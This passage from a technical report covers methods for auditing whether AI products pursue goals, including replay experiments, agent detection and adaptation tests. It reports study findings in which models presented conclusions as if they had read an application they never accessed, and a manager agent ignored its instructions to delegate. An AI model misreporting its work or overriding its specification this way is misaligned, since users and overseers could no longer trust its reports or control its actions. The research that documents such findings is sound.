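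*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes two interventions that help separate response from randomness. The first restores the exact state before a recorded step and lets the model choose again. Repeating this many times shows how much the choice varies by chance. The second replaces the observation before the model chooses. If the resulting actions differ from those in the first set by more than chance would explain, the system is responding to the observation.

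With System C, the auditor could pick a moment when the bank returned an error and have the model choose its next tool twenty times. The auditor would then replace the error with a payment confirmation and do the same. If the model used the backup channel 18 times after the error and never after the confirmation, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference. It is best to compare only the next action because, as Shah points out, redrawing an early step also redraws every random step after it, so a step irrelevant to the outcome can appear to affect it.

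One rerun of each kind isn't enough, even with the model's temperature (how randomly it picks words) set to zero. Shah explains that the outputs of models on a provider's servers still vary between runs at that setting, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did reproduce its output exactly.

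An auditor who reruns a system also has to decide whether to hold its tool responses fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the system calls its tools again and may get new responses, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen ones. Only the controlled replay isolates the system's own variation. The replay needs a rule for requests that the original run never made, since the saved responses don't cover them.

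Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of synthetic financial tasks and found that consistency depended heavily on whether decisions or tool calls were compared. When handling data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Full agreement also becomes less likely with more runs. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Agreement rates for two products are therefore comparable only if the auditor replays both the same number of times.

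When the same project's software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it recorded a default one, and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. For some cases it also saved empty lists in place of the tools' outputs. Mutual information calculated from such records would be meaningless, so an auditor should first check a few entries against the raw model output.

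Some variation between replays comes from the environment rather than the model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment for agents, and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. After they restored the declared settings, only 42 runs replayed faithfully. The number rose to 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. An auditor who skipped that reset might have attributed the environment's randomness to the agent.

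*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents an early tool for this kind of work, also called Chronicle. It records a run at each point where something unpredictable enters, then replays some of those points from the record while the rest run live. An auditor could use this design to replay all the responses from the agent's tools while only the model runs live. Its first test was small, with six recorded failures and simulated model calls.

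### Rebuilding the flow chart from traces

Replay works on one step at a time, so the auditor needs to know which steps are worth replaying. Process mining, which reconstructs a flow chart from event logs, can help identify them and partly makes up for missing source code. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied it to a calculator built from three language-model agents. They ran the calculator 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and looked for places where the runs took different paths.

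They divide these splits into decision points, which the developers specified, and variation points, which arise because the model behaves inconsistently. Developers treat variation points as faults to fix, but they interest an auditor because the model might be choosing there, whereas decision points are likely to be scripted branches. Every run in this experiment had the same input, however, so the splits came from random draws or from reactions to earlier ones. The auditor would need to add runs with different inputs and calculate the mutual information at each split.

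The reconstructed chart also showed behaviour that the specification ruled out. The developers had told a manager agent to delegate all calculations, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. It kept calling some tools after the researchers gave it an empty tool list, and stopped only when they also tightened the written instructions.

Fournier and colleagues also work out how many runs such an analysis needs. To estimate the share *p* of runs that take a branch, to within a margin *E* at 95% confidence, the number of runs is

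*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

For the split they studied, a margin of error of five percentage points required about 157 runs, and they had 122. Rare branches require more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that 1% of runs take, the number of runs *n* must satisfy 0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* must be at least 299. A month of logs from a busy payment system may well be enough for common branches, but it could easily miss a route the system takes only in emergencies.

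A regular pattern in the traces may also come from the underlying model and have little to do with the product's goal. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) examines 27,803 traces from 80 models and 50 harnesses (orchestration code). After controlling for the task and the harness, it finds stable patterns of behaviour attributable to the model. If System C always searched the ledger twice, for example, the repetition might come from its model.

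### Detecting agents from the outside

Website operators see only a visitor's requests, clicks and answers, much as a supplier sees only System C's emails. They have no log of what the system itself observed. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early attempt to detect agents from this limited evidence. The attempt used embedded instructions and questions to distinguish language models from ordinary bots, and response times to distinguish language models from people.

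Xu and Li (2026) developed a more systematic version in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They generated long passages and questions that require understanding the text. Eight language models answered 85–100% of the questions correctly, while two rule-based scripts got 21% and 4%. Xu and Li also recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by people, bots and agents, and trained four classifiers on features such as timing and page activity. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on test visits. They identified every human visit correctly and erred only in telling bots from agents, which is the distinction an auditor cares about. Two of the four labelled about 13% of bot visits as agents.

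The reading test has a more basic limitation for an audit because Xu and Li set out to verify only "language model participation", meaning that a model interprets information, selects an action or produces a response. System A would qualify because a model reads its invoices. Xu and Li also note that a client could use a model to pass the challenge and a script for everything else.

Detectors that rely on behaviour can be very accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with agency. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) separated agents from people and bots without error in 30 training runs. They had expected to recognise agents by their pauses to think followed by bursts of action, but the features designed to capture this pattern proved unnecessary. The classifiers relied instead on side effects of Playwright, a tool that lets programs control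 a browser, such as missing mouse movements. All the agent sessions came from Claude using Playwright, and the bot data were synthetic. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would distinguish an agent from a script that used the same tool.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that such detectors measure decision-making. Its classifier used network and browser features to distinguish six web agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier was probably recognising the software around the model. Such a classifier could help an auditor check which framework a vendor uses, but a vendor could put a script inside the same framework.

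### Comparing a mechanical rule with a goal

Unlike these methods, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) accounts for what a system is trying to achieve. It turns Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation by comparing how well two kinds of description predict the same trace. A "device" description maps inputs directly to actions, while an "agent" description assumes a goal and predicts the actions that would serve it.

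Since nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal applies, the method averages over many of each. Let *x* be the recorded observations and *y* the recorded actions. The device mixture is

*M*_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*),

where *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the recorded actions under one mechanical rule, and *w*_d is the weight of that rule before anyone sees the evidence. The agent mixture is a similar sum over goals *u*:

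*M*_g(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*).

To calculate π_u, one works out the best actions for goal *u* in each situation, then assumes that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake otherwise. The method averages over values of ε, so it doesn't need to assume how competent the system is. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

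Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the type of square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives negative log likelihoods, which are lower when a description predicts the path better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
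|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A difference of *k* between the two columns corresponds to odds of *e*^*k* to one. For the straight path, the odds are about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The fourth path shows that a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent, because it is hard to explain with a mechanical rule how the system reached a distant balloon at all.

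The score of 30.3 for the path that switches balloons depends on the assumption that an agent can change goals but becomes less likely to do so as time goes on. When Orseau and colleagues required a single goal throughout, the agent score worsened to 92.1, and the device description would have scored better. An auditor should therefore decide how much switching to allow before looking at the log, because with unlimited switching almost any behaviour would fit some series of goals.

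The random path gets a posterior of 0.92 for "device", but this doesn't mean a mechanical rule explains it well. A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either description. If "noise" were a third option and all three had equal priors, it would get about 95% of the posterior. An auditor testing stochastic pipelines should include the noise option.

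In the constructed invoice example, an auditor could apply the method to days when payments exceed the £50,000 limit. System B's script pays the invoices with the earliest due dates first, while pursuing the documented goal means first paying those that would cost most to delay. Suppose a product's log contains ten days on which the two principles pick different invoices, and the product makes the cheaper choice on nine of them. If a system following either principle departs from it 10% of the time, the odds in favour of the goal are 0.9⁹ × 0.1 to 0.1⁹ × 0.9, or about 43 million to one.

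Those odds would no longer favour the goal if the auditor also considered a script that sorts invoices by the cost of delay, because it predicts the same actions. The method can only provide evidence against scripts that somebody thought to include. Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible program, with a weight of 2^−*ℓ* for a program *ℓ* bits long. This doesn't solve the problem, because some of those programs plan towards goals themselves, so the penalty for describing an agent as a device is at most the number of bits needed to add a planner.

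Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge. A thermostat's rule is about as simple as its goal, so it could be classed as either an agent or a mechanism. AlphaGo's policy network is entirely reactive, since it can choose strong Go moves without searching ahead, but describing it as trying to win is far shorter than listing its weights.

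*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single yes-or-no decision, its rule is already so short that a goal can't describe its behaviour more briefly. The approach also considers only what a system actually did, so it can mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, which reduces the flow as well as any agent could but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

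A well-designed payment script can perform well in an ordinary month because it meets the conditions its developers planned for, so that month's logs may not distinguish it from an agent. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Ordinary logs rarely include a change in how a system's actions affect the world, so the auditor usually has to create one.

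## Changing the environment to test for adaptation

An auditor can test whether a product adapts by changing the effects of one of its actions and seeing whether it starts to act differently. The theory behind this kind of experiment comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

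### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

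*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds the other 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two success rates swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should switch to going left. The table lists other changes.

| Moves as chosen (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
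| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | Right |

In the last two rows, the world has changed but right is still the better choice, so even a perfect agent would behave as before. An auditor who tested a product with a change like these would wrongly conclude that it can't adapt.

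A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. These three variables are object-level nodes, which record what happens in a single trial. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism node for each variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, *p*. The mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location, *q*, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

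In most physical systems the mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, making the ice more slippery doesn't move the cheese. But changing either *p* or *q* can change the mouse's decision rule, so the graph must include arrows from those two mechanisms to the rule. The method looks for arrows like these, which run from the consequences of an action back to the rule that selects it.

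### From experiments to a labelled decision

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the arrows by experiment. For every pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second behaves differently.

The algorithm then makes two checks on each arrow between mechanisms. The first is whether the decision rule still responds to changes in a variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut that variable off from everything it affects. The mouse's rule still responds to the cheese's location, because getting the cheese is the last step in the chain. It stops responding to the ice once the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The mouse therefore cares about the cheese for its own sake and about its position only as a means. The second check is whether the response disappears when the choice no longer affects anything, because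 a mouse that gets the same result whichever way it turns has no reason to adjust its rule.

An arrow is terminal if it passes both checks. The second algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility (something the agent values) if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows to the same agent. Nobody has to say beforehand which variable is the decision-maker. If X causes Y, Y causes Z and no arrows connect their mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agent.

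The proof that these labels are correct assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available action and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. No auditor can meet these conditions. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which the method still finds a real decision but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The graph must include an outcome that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, some available change must alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond.

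That last condition rules out one-off disturbances. If someone snatches the cheese away once, the mouse learns nothing about where cheese usually is. The change has to last, and the mouse has to be able to discover it, for instance over repeated trials.

A LessWrong reader commenting on Kenton and colleagues' work objected that "agent" already means too many things and proposed "consequentialist" instead. That term is quite accurate for this experiment, which tests whether consequences shape behaviour, only one of the four properties an auditor has to check.

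### Turning the method into an audit protocol

The auditor first chooses a link between an action and an outcome that matters to the product's documented goal. In the invoice example, the link is that paying through the main channel gets the money to the supplier. There must be another way to reach the same outcome, and the auditor should work out in advance which action is best before the change and which is best after it.

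Next, the auditor changes the link in a test copy and leaves the instructions alone. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated this step for agents that work on the command line. Their software finds an assumption that successful runs relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder, and makes it false. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds. An auditor should make both checks too, because the test can't show whether an agent adapts if the old method still works or the task has become impossible.

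The system must also be able to discover the change before it acts. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test can fail to meet this requirement. In one experiment, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. An agent could discover this by looking the reservation up again. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but the contrary evidence had appeared before it first used the report in only 17 of those. In the other 84, the agent could not have been ignoring that evidence when it first used the report, because the evidence appeared afterwards (27 runs) or never appeared (57 runs).

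Small interface details had a large effect. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to check the reservation cut the number of runs with a check from 61 to 18 out of 115, and raised the number that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115. The auditor should therefore put the evidence where the system normally looks before acting, and record when it appeared in each run.

The control is a sham change, which should be as noticeable as the real change but leave the consequences of every action the same. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell a system that adapts from one that behaves erratically whenever it meets something unfamiliar. A single timeout is another useful sham, because the sensible response is to try again. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) made 15% of valid tool calls time out at random. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried after 72% of these timeouts,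 while GPT-OSS 20B never did.

The auditor then repeats every condition, restoring the test copy and deleting any saved notes between runs. Otherwise, if System C found the change in its first run and saved a note about it, the next nineteen runs could all rely on that note, and the auditor would have one independent result instead of twenty.

### Results for Systems A, B and C

Suppose the auditor gives each of the three constructed systems a valid £2,000 invoice from a supplier whose recent payments appear in the ledger. The obvious change is to make the main payment channel return an error. A subtler change is to have the bank accept and confirm the payment, then send the money back overnight. In that condition, the ledger shows that the supplier's last three payments through the main channel were returned. The sham condition adds an equally prominent ledger notice about a new format for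 bank references, which doesn't affect payments. In a final condition, both channels send the money back, and the ledger shows this too.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each system tried the £5 backup channel. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Condition | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sham change | 0 | 0 | 2 |
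| Main channel returns an error | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Main channel confirms payments, then returns the money | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Both channels return the money | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To compare System C's 1 run in 20 with its 17 in 20, the auditor can use Fisher's exact test. There were 18 backup payments in the 40 runs. If the change had made no difference, those 18 would be scattered at random between the two conditions, and the chance that exactly one fell among the 20 unchanged runs would be

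C(20, 1) × C(20, 17) / C(40, 18) = 22,800 / 113,380,261,800,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding the chance of an even more lopsided split, and doubling the total to allow for a difference in the other direction, gives *p* ≈ 0.0000004, or about 4 in 10 million. (This *p* is a significance level and has nothing to do with the ice.) Comparing the changed runs with the sham runs gives about 3 in a million, so System C was responding to more than an unfamiliar entry in the ledger.

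The last row applies Kenton and colleagues' check that the response disappears when the choice makes no difference. System C stops paying £5 for the backup when the backup doesn't get the supplier paid either. A system that had only learned to associate returned payments with the backup channel would probably have kept using it.

System A fails every condition. Its code sends the invoice to the clerk when it detects an error and otherwise pays through the main channel, regardless of what happened to earlier payments. System B's model reads the supplier's history, so the returned payments might lead it to label more invoices as disputes. That would be a change of behaviour, but the dispute script only asks the supplier for a corrected invoice, which doesn't help anyone get paid. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand which changes of behaviour would serve the goal.

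### How a script can pass

System B passes the error condition more convincingly than System C. Its change from 0 runs in 20 to 20 in 20 has a probability of about 1 in 70 billion under Fisher's test. The test detects a change in behaviour, not who worked out the new behaviour. In this case the developers did, when they wrote the fallback.

The causal graph helps explain the mistake. System B always follows the same rule: it tries the main channel, then uses the backup if an error comes back. The rule seems to change if the auditor records only which channel made the payment. Adding a node for the error message shows that only the rule's input changed. Kenton and colleagues accept that the variables in a graph partly determine what counts as a decision. An auditor with the source code should therefore list every error message and condition that already has its own branch, and test changes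 that aren't on the list.

An auditor who cannot see the code can prepare a large pool of changes and draw several at random after the vendor has frozen the version to be tested. If the developers foresaw half the changes in the pool, a script that handles only those has a 50% chance of passing one change but only a 3% chance of passing five. If they foresaw 80%, it would pass all five about a third of the time, so a mature product with many fallbacks needs a longer test.

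A script can also handle unforeseen changes by trying every option. Toh and colleagues' experiment offers a way to detect this. They gave models 28 tools with meaningless names and, between tasks, rotated seven of the names in a cycle. A model that called a familiar name and got the wrong tool could try that tool's old name next, and follow the cycle to the one it wanted. With a complete record of the tools, this takes at most six extra calls, compared with an average of 14 for a blind search. Even the best models rarely did it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 18 of 20 episodes after the names moved, but its successful episodes took an average of 152 actions, up from 81 when the names stayed the same. Counting attempts as well as successes would show whether a product uses what it has learned or just works through a list.

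### How an agent can fail

A failure to adapt is harder to interpret, because an agent may lack the skill to adapt. Singh and colleagues tested seven models in a loop where the model chose each command, so an auditor reading the code would classify all seven systems as model-directed. When one assumption no longer held, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53% on the easiest of three sets of tasks, and from 64% to 38% and from 56% to 40% on the other two.

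How well a model did on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the easiest tasks before the change and 61.9% after it, while Kimi-2.6 fell from 92.7% to 74.7%. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues built the altered tasks from its successful runs and kept only those it could solve at least once. Even so, its success rate on the easiest tasks fell from 97% to 74.5%.

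The failures often came after the model had noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Grok-4.20 more often failed to work out the cause. A GPT-5.5-based judge classified these stages, so the exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable.

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but didn't say how to handle it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. An auditor should run a similar version whenever a product fails. If the product then succeeds, it can adapt its policy but had trouble discovering or diagnosing the change. If it still fails, it may lack the skill or be following a fixed script, and the auditor can try a simpler change to find out which.

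Other experiments point to the same weakness. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that success fell sharply across 15,456 altered tasks, especially when the changes affected what tools returned. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), in which hidden rules change over time, describes current agents as limited in their ability to explore and adapt.

In tests by Toh and colleagues, 15 models completed 93% of episodes under normal conditions, but 3% when the tools had meaningless names that moved, calls failed at random and some tasks had time limits. Meaningless names alone reduced the rate to 32%, so most of the drop had little to do with adaptation. Moving the names reduced it further, to 23%. More capable models released since then may fail less often.

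Twenty runs may be too few to detect a weak agent. If a less capable model in System C had used the backup in 6 runs after the change, compared with 1 before, Fisher's test would give *p* ≈ 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The auditor should report this as inconclusive and run more tests.

Some agents fail because they rely too much on their tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false tool results. The models repeated the false content in their final answers 68.0% of the time for web searches, 40.1% for summaries written by another model and 35.5% for calculations. They often made extra tool calls, and their recorded reasoning sometimes included doubts about the result or even the right answer, but they still passed on the false one. A test for adaptation should instead change what actions do and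 keep the tools' reports accurate. If the bank in the invoice test had also falsified the ledger, even a good agent would have kept using the main channel.

A system may also change its method in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the tool for reading applications to a university's financial-aid portal. Two models used other tools, then presented their conclusions as if they had read the application. An auditor who recorded only that the models switched tools would have counted this as a success.

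### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count an existing thermostat as an agent. But if the designers had known how the heater would work, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

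They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. The learned policy stops changing once training ends. It might play a game very well, but it won't adapt if a button starts doing something else. Retraining would produce a different policy, so the training process and the policy together count as an agent, but the policy generally doesn't count as one by itself.

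Counting the creation process makes sense for studying where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but it is much less useful for detecting agent washing. A vendor's developers would eventually fix any script that stopped paying suppliers, so every maintained product would pass. For this reason, the system boundary set for Systems A, B and C excludes the developers and the model's training.

### Language models that adapt without retraining

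A language model's weights are normally frozen, like a learned game-playing policy. If System C's model is described as a fixed rule that takes everything in its context (the text it receives) and produces the next tool call, then experiments can change only the rule's input, and System C would fail along with the thermostat. But the way System C handles the next invoice does change once its context contains a record of returned payments, so one could test that instead.

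Kenton and colleagues' analysis of repeated trials supports the second description. They discuss a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the most reward. Its code stays the same, but its choice in the second round depends on its reward in the first. When they combine the rounds into a single graph, an arrow runs from the reward mechanism to the policy, and their method labels the choice as a decision. A language model's context and saved notes can serve the same purpose as the bandit's record of past rewards.

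This doesn't completely separate System C from System B, whose fallback is also a fixed rule with changing input. The model may have learned many ready-made fallbacks in training. A model trained on many accounts of failed payments might try a second channel out of habit, much as the thermostat follows its designers' plan. The auditor can test for this with a consequence that no training text would suggest. For instance, the bank in the test copy might accept only payments whose reference ends with the supplier's postcode, and explain this in a ledger entry.

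Toh and colleagues' random tool names serve the same purpose, since a model can't have learned them in training. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes in which the names stayed the same and all 20 in which some moved. This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can adapt within its context to a new arrangement.

The auditor can also test where a product stores what it has learned. For example, the auditor could let System C discover a change on the first day, then delete its notes before the second day in half the runs. If only the runs with notes go straight to the backup channel, the adaptation is stored in the notes. If the runs without notes do so too, the system is probably rediscovering the change from the ledger each morning.

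Saved notes can also make it harder for a system to adapt. In Toh and colleagues' experiment, adding a persistent memory raised Qwen 3.6 27B's completion rate from 25% to 40% when names moved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose too, but the model called outdated names slightly more often, 2.76 times per task compared with 2.38 without the memory.

Some products learn about their surroundings only at the start. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a method where a model explores a new environment before it receives any tasks. The model writes down rules about what each action does, then works on later tasks with those rules in its context. If a vendor runs this exploration only at installation, the rules will be out of date after the environment changes. The auditor should test such a product as its customers use it, and note whether anything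 triggers a new exploration.

A model adapts within its context, but training affects how well it does so. When Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on unaltered tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks had altered environments, success on new altered tasks reached about 28%. An update to the underlying model could therefore change an audit's result even if the vendor's own code stays the same.

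### What adapting to many changes requires

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) exclude retraining by considering a fixed policy that receives a description of the change as an input. They conclude that such a policy must contain a causal model of the environment to perform well under many different changes, meaning information about which variables affect which others and how strongly.

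They measure performance by regret, the amount by which a policy's expected result falls short of the best possible. If a policy has zero regret under every change in a large set, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the exact causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects the outcome it is trying to achieve. If it has a small regret δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and may miss very weak causal links. Both results hold for almost all environments, except those where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for any of these changes.

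The proof works by mixing changes in different proportions and finding the point at which the best choice switches. As a simplified example, suppose the main payment channel fails in a share *f* of runs, each failure leads to a £50 late fee, and the backup always works but costs £5. The backup is worth using when 50*f* > 5, so a system that minimises cost should switch when the failure rate passes 10%. If the late fee rises to £100, it should switch at 5%. A system that gets the switching point right each time must contain information about how failures lead to fees. An auditor could look for such points by varying the failure rate in the test copy, although each rate would need its own set of runs.

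The theorems don't strictly cover this example, because they apply only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosing a patient or classifying an image, and a payment changes the ledger and the supplier's bank balance. Richens and Everitt expect that the results can be extended to decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related claim, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that are random or only partly visible.

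The theorems also apply to scripts. If developers wrote the formula 50*f* > 5 into a script, it would contain that piece of the causal model. But to make a script handle every possible change, they would have to write down a model of the whole environment, which is why scripted fallbacks run out as the auditor's changes become more varied. The theorems require good performance under changes to every relevant variable and under all mixtures of those changes. An audit with five or ten changes covers a tiny part of that range, so a pass is evidence only about the causal links that those changes disturbed.

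## Testing whether a goal persists

Goal persistence is continued pursuit of the same goal through obstacles, interruptions and the passage of time. A product can adapt to a change without having this persistence. For example, it might find another way to pay one invoice on Monday, but by Friday no longer be tracking a second invoice that was awaiting a supplier's reply. To test for persistence, an auditor needs to score how well a goal explains the product's behaviour, then check whether the score stays high when the product meets an obstacle or interruption.

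### Scoring behaviour against a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Like Orseau and colleagues' method, it is based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, but it measures how goal-directed the system is instead of the probability that it is an agent.

A goal doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because a clumsy system and a skilful one can pursue the same goal. The method therefore considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it finds the policy that achieves exactly that much on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Making the policy random in every other respect avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies have the form

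π_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β · *U*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β · *U*(*a*′, *s*)),

where *U*(*a*, *s*) is how well action *a* is expected to serve the goal in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets the level of competence. At zero the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more often.

The score is the predictive gain over chance at whichever β fits best:

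MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their gains add up. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, because exp(ln 2) = 2, exp(−ln 2) = 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, little more than a quarter of the maximum of 0.69 that it would score if it always went to the cheese.

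MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the goal's values, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. An auditor can count costs in pounds or pence and only has to get their relative sizes right, such as how bad a late payment is compared with a £5 fee. The scale factor can also be negative, so a system that did all it could to pay late would score as highly as one that always paid on time. The auditor therefore has to check separately that the product does better than chance.

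The score ranges from zero, for a policy that picks uniformly at random, to the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, which a system reaches by always taking the only best action. Because this maximum rises with the number of decisions, a product that makes fifty choices a day can outscore a more reliable one that makes five. Auditors should compare products on the same task or divide each score by its maximum.

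Finally, the score is zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect. If two payment channels charged the same fee, a vendor couldn't claim that its product picked between them to save money.

In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues confirmed that the score fell as they made a policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because many policies could then reach it, so reaching it was weaker evidence of a goal. For the same reason, an auditor who tests a system only on easy invoices will learn little about whether it has a goal.

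The constructed adaptation results for Systems A, B and C show a limit of the score. The comparison combines the 20 runs with no change and 20 runs in which the main channel had a fault, and it counts the backup channel as the right choice only when there was a fault.

| Fault in half of the runs | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel returns an error | 0 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
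| Main channel confirms payments, then returns the money | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

System B gets the maximum score in the first row because its developers scripted that fallback. The score measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, and a good script is very predictable. But System B's score drops to zero when its developers didn't foresee the fault. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour well only in familiar conditions.

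The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the auditor measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed when the goal is its own actions. The goal should therefore be an outcome in the world, such as a supplier being paid, rather than a tool call or a message. To calculate the score, the auditor needs a working copy of the environment in which to run other policies.

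### Separating willingness from ability

A low score could mean that a product isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't much good at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀).

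*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of random actions, and *R*\* is the best result the model's ability allows. A model can do a task badly and still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

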